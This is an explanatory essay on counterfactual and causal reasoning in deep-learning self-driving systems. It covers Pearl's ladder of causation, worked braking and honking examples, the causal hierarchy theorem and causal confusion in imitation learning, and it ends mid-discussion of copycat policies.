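# Whether Deep-Learning Driving Systems Can Reason Counterfactually, and Why It Matters

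## Three kinds of question about a driving scene

A self-driving car's software turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into steering, throttle and braking, and deep neural networks now do much of that work. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by fitting the function to data, mostly recordings of people driving. If the network captures the fact that wet roads lengthen braking distances, or that a ball rolling into the street may have a child behind it, it does so because the recordings contain traces of that fact, not because anyone wrote it in.

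Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different. People do this after a near miss, and courts do it after a crash. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work supplies most of the subject's vocabulary, holds that systems trained only on passively collected data cannot answer "what if" questions. How far that applies to cars depends partly on the design of the driving system and partly on the question, since "what if" questions vary considerably in difficulty.

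### The main designs and how they learn

The older design divides driving among four modules. A perception module finds the cars, pedestrians and lane markings around the ego vehicle (the car whose driving system is under discussion). A prediction module estimates where other road users will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns that path into movements of the pedals and wheel. Engineers develop each module separately, against its own target. A detector typically learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. A predictor learns from recorded tracks, using the first seconds of each track to predict the rest. The planner has usually been a set of hand-written rules, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, judge that such rules often fail to cover the vast number of situations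 on the road. Dividing the system makes faults easier to trace, but it also lets errors accumulate from one module to the next. For example, if the perception module misses a pedestrian, the planning module can't take that pedestrian into account.

An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one neural network trained to turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands. The idea goes back to 1988, when a system named ALVINN used a simple network to steer from a camera and a laser range finder. Some end-to-end models still have recognisable perception and prediction stages, but these stages pass internal features to one another instead of finished boxes and tracks, and training adjusts them all together to improve the final plan.

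Most of this training is imitation learning, in which a driving policy (the function from situation to action) learns to reproduce what expert drivers did. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs a situation s with the expert's action a. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average distance between the policy's output for s and the recorded a. No one has to define good driving, because the expert's behaviour serves as the definition. One of the method's known weaknesses is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on a signal that accompanies the right action in the data but does not cause it. The alternative is reinforcement learning, where the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward, for instance for making progress without a collision. Some of those actions are dangerous, so nearly all reinforcement learning for driving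 happens in simulators.

A world model instead predicts how a scene will develop, usually given a planned action of the ego vehicle. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts world models by whether they predict future camera images, a three-dimensional grid of which space is occupied, or compressed internal features that a person could not view. A world model too is trained on recordings. It receives the last few moments of a drive and the action the driver then took, and learns to predict what the sensors recorded next. After training, a planner can feed in several candidate actions and compare the predicted futures.

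Some world models extrapolate from past observations alone. *VGGT-VLA-World* (2026) distinguishes these from "world-action models", which also take the ego vehicle's action as an input. But the action may not affect the prediction even when it is an input. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) describes a failure in which the network continues the motion it has already observed and treats the action as optional.

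The newest family is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images, produces text about the scene and outputs a driving path. Its core is a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text. An added component converts the core's internal state into waypoints, steering values or a choice among ready-made paths. The inputs can also include the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". Some VLAs use one network for everything. In others, which Hu and colleagues call dual-system, the language model reasons slowly and passes guidance to a faster planner that drives the car. The driving-specific training relies mainly on written scene descriptions and recorded paths, which *ExploreVLA* (2026) considers a rather thin signal. VLAs are attractive partly because engineers can inspect the text they produce. According to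 *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), a model that goes straight from images to actions offers no principled way to examine its internal reasoning.

In practice, the categories overlap. Several end-to-end planners contain a small world model, and some VLAs predict future images as part of their training.

Researchers test all of these designs in two ways. An open-loop test scores a model's outputs against a recording. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, normally in a simulator, so that its actions affect what happens next. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that has to merge into a turning lane, where merging at once and merging a little later are both fine. If the driver in the recording merged at once, an open-loop test penalises a model that would have waited. Finding out what would have happened if the car had waited requires a closed-loop test.

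### A pedestrian 24 metres ahead

A small example shows how the "what if" questions differ. A pedestrian steps into the road 24 m in front of a car, and the car starts to brake after 0.5 s. It slows by 8 m/s every second on a dry road and by 3 m/s every second on a slippery one. Nine in ten drives are on dry roads. Drivers adapt their speed to the surface. On slippery roads, 80% travel at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) and the rest at 15 m/s (54 km/h). On dry roads, 10% travel at 12 m/s and the rest at 15 m/s.

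The figures are fictitious, but the physics is standard. A car with speed v and deceleration a travels 0.5v metres before the brakes engage and v²/(2a) metres afterwards. At 12 m/s on a dry road, it stops in 6 + 9 = 15 m, well within the 24 m available. On a slippery road, it needs 6 + 24 = 30 m, which is 6 m too many. If the car cannot stop in time, its impact speed is √(v² − 2a(24 − 0.5v)). The results for the four combinations over 1,000 drives are as follows:

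| Road | Speed | Drives in 1,000 | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 12 m/s | 90 | 15 m | stops in time |
| Dry | 15 m/s | 810 | 21.6 m | stops in time |
| Slippery | 12 m/s | 80 | 30 m | collides at 6 m/s |
| Slippery | 15 m/s | 20 | 45 m | collides at 11.2 m/s |

At these two speeds the road alone settles whether there is a collision. The speed settles how hard it is.

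### What the logs show

Suppose an analyst has the logs of these drives, which record speed and outcome but not road surface. Of the 170 cars driving at 12 m/s, 80 (47%) hit the pedestrian. Of the 830 driving at 15 m/s, 20 (2.4%) did.

Pearl calls this level of question "association". Its typical form is "how would seeing X change my belief in Y?", and its notation is the ordinary conditional probability, here P(collision | 12 m/s) = 0.47. This answer is correct, and it is useful to someone who knows only that a car was doing 12 m/s when the pedestrian stepped out. They should worry more than if it had been doing 15 m/s, because a slow car is a sign of a bad road. A neural network that learned from these logs to forecast collisions from speed would produce the same two figures, and its forecasts would remain accurate on further drives by the same population of drivers.

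The figures are absurd as advice on how fast to drive. Taken that way, they would mean that slowing down multiplies the danger nearly twentyfold. The road surface is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them go together without either causing the other. Slippery roads make careful drivers slow down and also make cars more likely to hit pedestrians.

### Setting the speed instead of observing it

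To find the effect of the speed itself, one needs an account of how speeds and collisions come about. The standard form for such an account is the structural causal model, a set of equations that say how its causes and some unobserved background factors produce each variable. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; one function for each explained variable, which computes it from its causes and the background; and a probability distribution over the background. For the pedestrian the package looks like this:

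- The background consists of the road, which is slippery with probability 0.1, and the driver's disposition D, a number that falls anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal chance and stands for everything else that makes one person drive more slowly than another.
- The speed depends on both. On a slippery road it is 12 m/s if D is below 80 and otherwise 15. On a dry road it is 12 m/s if D is below 10 and otherwise 15.
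- The impact speed depends on the road and the car's speed, through the braking formula, and is zero if the car stops within 24 m.

All the randomness in this model comes from the background variables, the road and D. Once their values are set, the equations determine everything else. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction, so changing the road changes the speed, but changing the speed does not change the road.

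An intervention question is about what happens if one does something. The notation do(x) means setting a variable to x by action, as opposed to observing that it has the value x. Modelling do(12 m/s) means replacing the equation for speed with "speed = 12" and leaving everything else unchanged. The road then has no influence on speed. Every car travels at 12 m/s, whereas before the intervention the cars at that speed were mostly those of careful people on bad roads. One in ten of all cars is on a slippery road, so 10% collide.

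The same surgery with 15 m/s also gives a collision rate of 10%. In this example, forcing every car to slow from 15 to 12 m/s would therefore prevent no collisions, but it would cut the impact speed from 11.2 to 6 m/s and the impact energy by about 70%. Someone looking at the logs alone could have concluded something close to the opposite.

There are two honest ways to reach the 10% without already having the full model. One is an experiment: fit the cars with speed limiters and let a coin decide which cars get which limit, so that the road has no bearing on the choice. The other works from logs, provided that they record the road surface. Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, gives the recipe for a case of this shape. Take the collision rate at 12 m/s separately for each kind of road, then weight the rates by how common each kind of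 road is overall:

P(collision | do(12)) = 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1

The misleading 47% comes from weighting the same two collision rates by 0.47 and 0.53, the mix of roads among people who chose to go slowly. The correction is easy once one knows to correct for the road, but it assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both speed and collisions. If tired drivers went slower and braked later, the formula would give a wrong answer with no sign of the error. Pearl's own example has the same structure, with a drug in place of the speed and gender in place of the road. In that example, the data could not reveal such an error even in principle, and the answer depends entirely on its causal assumptions.

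Bareinboim and colleagues construct a similar reversal in medicine. Physicians in their example mostly give a drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug appears to help in the records, where 74% of patients who took it survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But it does harm on average, since 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% would survive if nobody did.

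### One particular collision

A single car in the logs was travelling at 15 m/s and hit the pedestrian. Would it have hit him if it had been travelling at 12 m/s?

This is a counterfactual question in the strict sense, because it is about what would have happened in this particular case if something had been different. The 10% figure does not answer it, because that figure covers every car on every road, while the collision is evidence about which road this was. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step calculation that uses this evidence.

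1. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what somebody observed in it. A car at 15 m/s stops in time on a dry road. This one did not stop in time, so the road was slippery, and the probability of a slippery road rises from 10% to 100%. (The driver's D must also have been 80 or more, though that has no bearing on the rest.)
2. Action performs the surgery from before. Strike out the equation for speed and write "speed = 12".
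3. Prediction runs the altered equations with the inferred circumstances. On a slippery road the car needs 30 m and has 24. It collides, with certainty, at 6 m/s instead of about 11.2.

The same equations give the speed that would have spared him. Solving 0.5v + v²/6 = 24 for v gives about 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h.

The chance of collision at 12 m/s is 47% in the logs, 10% if we impose that speed on every car, and 100% for this car on this day. These figures answer different questions, so none is a better estimate than the others. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out, leaving the action step out of the recipe turns it into a calculation about association, and leaving out abduction turns it into one about intervention. In the example, learning that a car is doing 12 m/s raises the probability of a slippery road to 47%, so the predicted chance of collision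 is also 47%. Imposing 12 m/s with no evidence about the case leaves the probability of a slippery road at 10%.

An experiment cannot replace the abduction step. A trial that assigned speeds at random and recorded only speeds and collisions would show a 10% collision rate at both 12 and 15 m/s. One explanation is that the same drives end in a collision at either speed. Another is that one tenth of drives end in a collision only at 12 m/s and a different tenth only at 15, in which case slowing to 12 would have saved every pedestrian hit at 15. The braking physics rules out the second explanation, but the collision rates cannot, because each drive can be observed at only one speed.

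Step 1 gives a certain answer only because the model is simple. Suppose that one driver in a hundred, on any road and at either speed, is looking at a phone and takes a full second to start braking. On a dry road, such a driver needs 29 m to stop from 15 m/s and hits the pedestrian, but needs only 21 m from 12 m/s and stops in time. The 1,000 drives now include about eight of these collisions as well as the 20 on slippery roads. The probability that a collision at 15 m/s happened on a slippery road is therefore only 71%. Adding distracted drivers to the model thus changes the answer to "would it have hit him at 12?" from a certain yes to a 71% probability.

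Courts use counterfactuals of this kind to decide cases. Under the "but for" test, in Pearl's account, a defendant is responsible for an injury if, more likely than not, it would not have occurred without the defendant's action. If the speed limit in the simple version of the example was 12 m/s, the driver at 15 m/s was speeding, but the collision would have happened anyway, so the speeding explains only its severity. If the limit was 10 m/s, a driver obeying it would have stopped after 21.7 m, so the speeding caused the collision. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg worries that a prosecutor could show the jury a single convincing simulation of the crash without the speeding, when either side could have built a hundred with different endings. He would prefer that an expert run many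 simulations and report how often the speed made a difference.

The recipe keeps the background the same in the real and imagined cases and changes the speed by fiat. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts this with another way of reading counterfactuals, in which the laws stay the same and the background shifts to accommodate the change. A witness who says "if she had been doing 12, she would have been a more careful person, and she would have braked sooner too" is reasoning this way. Although this reading is natural, it brings confounding back into a judgment about the effect of speed, because it changes the driver along with the speed.

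### "What if I brake now?"

"What if I brake now?" is an intervention question, while "Would braking earlier have saved the pedestrian?" is a counterfactual one. The questions sound similar, and many papers on driving call both counterfactual, as people do in everyday speech.

The chance that braking at once will save a pedestrian can differ from the chance that it would have saved one who was hit. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes the instant a pedestrian appears 24 m ahead. It needs 14.1 m to stop on a dry road and 37.5 m on a slippery one, so before the road condition is known, braking at once has a 90% chance of working. Now suppose the car instead braked after half a second and hit him. The collision shows that the road was slippery, so even if the car had braked at once, it would still have hit him, at 9 m/s. To stop in time, the driver would have had to brake 0.9 s before the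 pedestrian stepped out.

The loose usage appears in Pearl's own writing. His "prospective" counterfactuals predict the average effect of an action under consideration, while his "retrospective" ones look back at a case whose outcome is known. The three-level scheme calls the prospective kind intervention, and experiments can in principle test it, but there may be no experiment that can test the retrospective kind. A paper that reports "counterfactual reasoning" in a driving model may therefore mean either ability, and a test of one is weak evidence of the other.

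Choosing what to do next is a question of intervention. Pearl writes the rational choice as the action x that maximizes the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | do(x)) × value(outcome). The past matters to this choice only as evidence about the present. If the wheels slipped slightly at the last junction, the car should update its estimate of the road and its prediction of what braking will do, but the question is still one of intervention. A researcher could test it by randomly assigning speeds to cars whose wheels had just slipped. But no experiment can make cars that have already hit someone at 15 m/s arrive at 12 m/s instead. Such counterfactual questions come up after a crash, when an engineer wants to know which change would have prevented it, or an insurer wants to know who pays.

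## The argument that pattern-matching cannot answer "what if"

In their Wall Street Journal essay *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) imagine a self-driving car that has had an accident and asks itself: "What would have happened if I had not honked at the drunken pedestrian?" They hold that today's learning programs cannot ask this because they have no model of causes. They sketch a small part of such a model, in which liquor impairs judgment and impaired judgment makes people move erratically. An algorithm with this model could predict that certain pedestrians will react differently to a horn, and could explain afterwards why the car honked.

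*The Book of Why*, by Judea Pearl and the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie, came out at about the same time and puts the charge more bluntly. Its first chapter, *The Ladder of Causation*, places present-day learning machines on the level of association, along with the owl, which can work out where a rat will be in a moment without understanding why the rat goes there. According to the chapter, programmers who want a driverless car to react differently to new situations have to add the new reactions explicitly. The machine "will not figure out for itself" that a pedestrian holding a bottle of whiskey may respond differently to a horn.

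Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Engineers make a deep-learning driving system by fitting a function to passively collected data.
2. Passively collected data do not settle what an action would bring about, or what would have happened in a past case.
3. The system has no causal model from any other source.
4. Therefore it cannot answer "what if" questions, either about interventions or about counterfactuals.
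5. Reacting well to a new situation requires answers to such questions.
6. Therefore the system will react well to a new situation only if programmers write the reaction in.

Pearl and Mackenzie limit their conclusion about deep learning to systems that use "only rung-one data" and lack a causal model, and they make an exception for closed domains with unbreakable rules, such as chess. The claim about passive data is mathematical, but whether the argument applies to a particular car depends on what data its developers used and what the network learned from them.

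### The causal hierarchy theorem

Suppose that at a certain crossing drivers honk in half of their encounters with pedestrians at the kerb, and that half of the pedestrians wait while the other half step out. In the recordings the two have nothing to do with each other, and each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the encounters. It would be natural to conclude that the horn has no effect. There is indeed a causal model of that kind that fits the recordings, in which drivers honk at random and pedestrians wait at random. But another model fits them equally well. It has four kinds of encounter, all equally common:

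| What the driver does | Pedestrian's behaviour with a honk | Pedestrian's behaviour without one |
|---|---|---|
| honks | steps out | steps out |
| honks | waits | waits |
| stays silent | waits | steps out |
| stays silent | waits | waits |

In this model, drivers happen not to honk at the only pedestrians whom a horn would stop. If every driver honked, three quarters of the pedestrians would wait, compared with half in the model where the horn does nothing. Both models predict the same recordings, so even a billion more recordings would not help anyone choose between them. The example is adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues, who used a drug instead of a horn.

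They prove that such ambiguity is the norm. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural causal models with finitely many variables and no causal loops. For almost every such model, a second model matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention, and a third matches it on all observations and all experiments but differs on some counterfactual. "Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The claim about interventions has no exceptions, because for any model in which variables influence one another, one can build another in which a single hidden common cause produces the same correlations and no variable influences any other.

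A trial of random speeds could not show what would have happened in one particular collision, and a trial of random honking could not settle the case of Pearl's drunken pedestrian. Suppose that drivers toss a coin to decide whether to honk, and that half of the pedestrians wait when a driver honks and half wait when no one does. The horn may affect nobody, or half of the pedestrians may be sober and wait only if they hear a horn, while the other half are drunk and step out only if a horn startles them. Now suppose a driver honks and a man steps out. He would have stepped out anyway if the horn affects nobody, but he would have waited without the honk if horns startle drunk people. Researchers can tell which explanation is right only if they also record who is drunk.

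The theorem rules out getting causal answers from observations alone, but Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as ruling out causal inference in general. Modest assumptions, added to the observations, can make causal answers possible. Often a causal diagram is enough, which shows which variables respond directly to which and requires no equations. Under further assumptions, researchers can recover parts of the diagram itself from observations. Where science already supplies the mechanism, as Newtonian physics does for a braking car, one can calculate what an intervention would do. The reactions of other people on the road are harder to calculate, since nobody has equations for them.

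The theorem also leaves open how far apart the possible answers are. At the crossing, a quarter of the encounters included both a honk and a waiting pedestrian, and half included no honk. So if everyone honked, between a quarter and three quarters of the pedestrians would wait, whatever the true model. But in a city where drivers already honked in 98% of encounters, the same reasoning would narrow the range to two percentage points.

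### A missing cause or a missing example

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the recorded population perfectly, as if from infinitely many drives. Even then, confounding remains a problem. Pearl and Mackenzie's essay illustrates this with a drugstore program called Charlie. The store's records show no link between the price of toothpaste and the amount sold, so Charlie recommends a higher price, and customers leave. The link was missing because the previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so more records from that manager's time would have led to the same mistake.

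The difficulty with the whiskey bottle seems to be mostly a shortage of data, which the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't address. Probably few recordings show a driver honking at someone holding a bottle. If there were a hundred thousand, a network could learn how such people react, and its predictions would also hold when the car itself honks, provided the drivers who honked weren't responding to something the cameras missed.

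A causal model would still help, because it can combine facts learned separately (liquor impairs judgment, people with impaired judgment move erratically) into a prediction about a scene that nobody has recorded. Other kinds of model may be able to do this too. A network that had learned to expect unpredictable movement from people who sway or stumble might treat the man with the bottle the same way, without any representation of liquor. Also, someone or something has to supply the arrow from liquor to impaired judgment, and in the essay Pearl and Mackenzie draw it themselves. Adding an arrow by hand is programming too, though it takes less work than adding reactions one at a time, since the same arrow applies in many situations.

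### Simulators and the car's own actions

Much of the data for driving systems comes from intervention rather than passive observation. The Economist's *Hands off the wheel* describes virtual worlds in which driving software can drive. When the software brakes or swerves, the simulator computes the result, so each run is an intervention. In their table of the three levels, Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning under intervention and ordinary supervised learning under association. Developers can also use a simulator to produce counterfactuals, by restarting a drive from the same state with the same random numbers, changing one action and seeing what would have happened.

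All of this is knowledge about the simulated world. In that respect a simulator is much like chess, where Pearl and Mackenzie concede that machines can get beyond association because the rules are fixed. But a simulator's rules are someone's model of the street. If the designers left out drunk people, a policy will never encounter one in training, however long it practises. If they fitted the simulated pedestrians' reactions to recordings of human drivers, any confounding in the recordings carries over into the simulation. The simulation of tyres and brakes deserves more trust.

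Data from the car's own driving on real roads avoid one source of confounding. A human driver may honk because of something that never reaches the log, such as a look on a pedestrian's face. The software's decisions depend on its inputs, all of which the company can store. So among encounters with the same inputs, whether the car honks can't reflect anything else about the pedestrian. But if the software always responds to the same inputs in the same way, these encounters can't show what happens when it acts differently. The company would have to run different versions side by side or randomise a little. That may be acceptable for the timing of a gentle lane change, but not for whether to brake for a child.

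### Learning to experiment by imitation

Even purely passive training may enable a system to discover causes later. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this to learning science from a textbook of past experiments and then doing new ones. They built a simple game with five variables, A to E, which influence one another through links that change every round. The player first gets five moves to set variables and watch the effects, then must make one particular variable as large as possible. An expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the links and chose the best move. A neural network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. This method, called behaviour cloning, is also used to train many driving policies.

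D never influenced E in the training rounds, even indirectly, but in the test rounds the strongest influence on E ran through D. A network that had memorised which variables usually matter would have left D alone, but this one scored close to the maximum. Its moves also matched the expert's significantly better than they matched simple rules of thumb or choices based on correlation. In a larger version with ten variables, the game marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those, including in combinations that never came up in training.

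This result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. The network trained passively, but on recordings of experiments, and it carried out its own experiments at test time. When Lampinen and colleagues let it only observe at test time, that was not enough for it to find out what causes what. Their result still undermines the inference that a network trained on passive data cannot do so.

It's less clear how much a car could gain from this. Human drivers do run small experiments, such as touching the brakes to feel for ice or creeping forward at a junction to see whether the other driver yields, and a policy could learn these habits by imitation. But the game allowed enough moves to test every variable before anything was at stake. A car two seconds from a pedestrian can't try the horn, the brakes and the steering in turn to see which works best.

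A driving system could also get around the argument by learning from text, which is full of other people's causal conclusions. The language model inside a vision-language-action model learned from writing that presumably includes plenty about alcohol, so the system may contain the relevant fact even if no programmer added it for driving. Lampinen and colleagues cite critics who think language models merely recite causal knowledge from their training text. Reciting would be enough in the case of the man with the whiskey bottle, as long as it changed how the car drove.

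### Adapting to change requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes a mathematical case for the link Pearl draws between new situations and causal knowledge. It proves that any agent that makes good decisions across a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, regardless of how engineers built or trained the agent.

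In their setup, the environment is a causal Bayesian network, a causal diagram together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The changes are "local interventions", which reset or shift a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has happened but can't retrain.

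If the agent's regret is zero under all these changes, its decisions determine the whole causal diagram and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. If δ is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximation that may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions.

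The crossing from earlier shows how decisions can reveal cause and effect. Suppose a module only forecasts whether a pedestrian will wait, and scores one point for each correct forecast. It has no information about the individual pedestrian, only that somebody will sound a horn in a share q of the encounters and that in the rest the pedestrian will step out regardless. If the horn makes three quarters of people wait, the chance of waiting is 0.75q, and the best forecast changes from "steps out" to "waits" when q passes two thirds. If the horn does nothing, the chance is 0.5q, which never exceeds a half, so "waits" is never the better forecast. Anyone who sees where the forecasts change can therefore calculate the effect of the horn. The proof repeats this method for one variable after another until it has recovered the entire model.

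No driving system is known to meet the theorem's conditions, and two of them are especially demanding:

- The agent must do well under local interventions on every variable in the environment, in any mixture. Road testing covers a few changes, such as rain or a new city. The full set would include every relevant feature of the scene, forced to every possible value.
- The decision must not influence the things that determine the utility. A module that only forecasts can satisfy this. A module that steers can't, because other road users react to the car. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title announces that extension.

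Two further conditions are easier to meet. The best decision must depend on the environment, as it does when roads can be icy, and the theorem excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments in which some causes never affect the expected utility.

A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), studies agents whose actions do change the environment. It shows that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of goals, including ones that take many steps, must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that one can extract this model from its choices. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment. A car sees only part of the scene, and its goals are fairly uniform (get to the destination, don't hit anything), so the theorem does not establish that a competent driving policy contains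 such a model.

These results support Pearl's view that adapting to a broad range of changes requires causal knowledge. Adapting to small changes may not. Richens and Everitt note that deep networks exploit many other regularities, which may be enough for good decisions in many real tasks.

The results also make it harder to argue that a system lacks a causal model because of how it was trained. A network that adapted well enough would have one, even if its training looked unpromising. Pearl should have no objection to judging systems by performance, since *The Book of Why*, following Alan Turing, classifies them by the questions they can answer. Pearl and Mackenzie add that a system couldn't fake causal understanding by storing a list of answers, because even ten yes-or-no variables allow about 30 million questions.

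Richens and Everitt give an example of a passively trained network with something like an inner model. The network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. But Othello has fixed rules, so it falls under Pearl's exception for chess.

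The theorems don't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data are compatible with several models, an agent can't learn which is right, so it can't adapt reliably. The claim that an agent "must have learned a causal model" means that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions, not that the network contains a diagram that the planner uses. A causal Bayesian network is a model for intervention questions, and as Bareinboim and colleagues point out with their drug example, it does not generally contain enough information to answer counterfactual ones.

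### Maudlin's lamp

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who reviewed *The Book of Why* for Boston Review, thinks that counterfactuals don't deserve their own level. He asks the reader to imagine holding a fragile Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around. You could let go of the lamp to swat the fly, but you foresee that the lamp would shatter, so you hold on. If you accept that prediction, you must also accept that the lamp would have shattered if you had let go. Maudlin concludes that anyone who can reason about interventions can also reason about counterfactuals.

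He is right about the lamp. A dropped lamp always breaks, and one that stays in your hand doesn't. This is close to the exceptional case that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, where the effect always follows the cause and experiments therefore settle every counterfactual. But knowing only that half of all pedestrians wait, with or without a horn, doesn't settle whether this man would have stayed on the kerb if the driver had not honked, because both answers are consistent with that knowledge of interventions.

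Maudlin could accept this and still maintain that anyone who understands causes also understands counterfactuals, because the theorem is about which facts determine which others, not about what causal thinking requires. For cars, his point implies that where outcomes are nearly certain, as with braking on a surface of known grip, a system that correctly predicts the effects of its actions needs little more to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

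### Which level a car needs

The two examples about drunk pedestrians belong to different levels, although Pearl and Mackenzie use them for the same purpose. The example of the man with the whiskey bottle involves an intervention question, while the one about the honk before the accident involves a counterfactual question. A car that could answer only the intervention question could still get past the man safely.

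Counterfactuals matter more when learning from a single event. After a car honks at a man and hits him, its developers want to know whether the horn caused the crash. With data on thousands of similar encounters, they could compare honking with silence and would not need counterfactuals. But serious crashes are rare, and there may be only one like this. The developers then have to work through abduction, action and prediction for this one man, which requires a model of how sober and drunk people react.

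Counterfactuals can also show that a decision was right even though the same action does harm on average. In the medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, giving the drug to everybody would lower the survival rate. Among the patients who did not get it, only about 2% of those who died would have survived with it, while about 89% of those who survived would have died with it. The doctors were therefore withholding it from the right people, which the population averages do not show. A company that reviews when its cars honk could similarly misjudge them if it looked only at averages.

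Pearl and Mackenzie want to be able to ask a car why it honked. A counterfactual answer, such as "he would have walked in front of me if I hadn't honked," is much harder to support than an answer about interventions, such as "honking usually makes people step back."

Assigning blame is the clearest case of a task that needs counterfactuals, as the "but for" test illustrates. The legal scholar Wagner (2024) adds that causation matters even more under strict liability, where the claimant doesn't have to show a breach of duty. But investigators can do this reasoning months later, with physics, witnesses and as many simulations as they like, so the car doesn't have to. They need a good record from the car of its speed, wheel slip and camera images to infer whether the road was slippery or the man was drunk.

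## What driving policies learn by copying human drivers

Pearl's argument fits imitation learning better than most other ways of training a driving policy, because the policy learns only from recordings of what drivers saw and did. Given one recorded moment, the network might output six points, p₁ to p₆, for the car to pass through over the next three seconds. A common loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) is the average of the squared distances |pₜ − hₜ|² between these points and the points h₁ to h₆ on the driver's actual path. For each of the network's parameters, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It usually repeats this millions of times.

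A network trained to copy human drivers isn't given their reasons for acting. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the recording includes the pedestrian, the braking and everything else in view, and the network can lower its loss by using anything in the input that predicts the braking.

### A light on the dashboard

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A policy can match such recordings by braking whenever the light is on.

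A toy policy shows what goes wrong. Its only inputs are P, which is 1 if a pedestrian is in the road and otherwise 0, and B, which is 1 if the brake light is on and otherwise 0. Its output is the braking force w₁P + w₂B, where 1 means full braking. Suppose the recorded drivers brake fully for every pedestrian and for nothing else. Then P and B are equal in every frame, and the loss is zero as long as w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The following three policies all reproduce the recordings without error:

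| w₁ (pedestrian) | w₂ (light) | What happens on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The car brakes for the pedestrian and then drives on |
| 0 | 1 | The car never starts to brake |
| ½ | ½ | The car brakes at half force, then fully, and never lets go |

If both weights start at zero, training produces the result in the last row, because the two inputs are identical in the recordings and each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount. After the pedestrian has gone, the car keeps braking because its own braking keeps the light on.

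Realistic recordings would make this worse. Drivers also brake for red lights and roadworks, and the dashboard light comes on every time they brake, while a pedestrian is present only some of the time. The light is then the better predictor, so training favours it. Further recordings of human drivers wouldn't expose the fault, because the light and the braking go together there too. In Pearl's notation, the policy has learned P(braking | light on). On the road it needs P(braking | do(light on)), the chance that the human driver, who would presumably ignore the light, would brake if someone else had switched it on.

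De Haan and colleagues use the car only as an illustration. They ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the policy given this number predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions fitted held-out recordings better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with a wide spread).

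To fix this, they first train one network on the recordings, switching off a random subset of its inputs each time, so that it can act as a separate policy for every subset. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or about a billion for Pong, whose images they compressed to 30 numbers. Then they let the network play, using one subset per episode, and use a regression on the scores to estimate which inputs help. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong, the resulting policy did as well as one trained without the extra number.

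The second stage gets around the causal hierarchy theorem by running experiments. On a public road, this would mean finding out whether a policy ignores pedestrians by letting it drive and scoring the result. De Haan and colleagues also tried a safer method, asking the expert what to do in selected situations. This helped in the two control tasks but not in the Atari games.

### Repeating the last action

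The car's previous action is harder to hide from a policy than a dashboard light, which can be covered. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. Say the car waits for 20 seconds and then drives for 20, with its camera recording ten frames a second. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in only one of the 400 frames, but on the road it would never set off.

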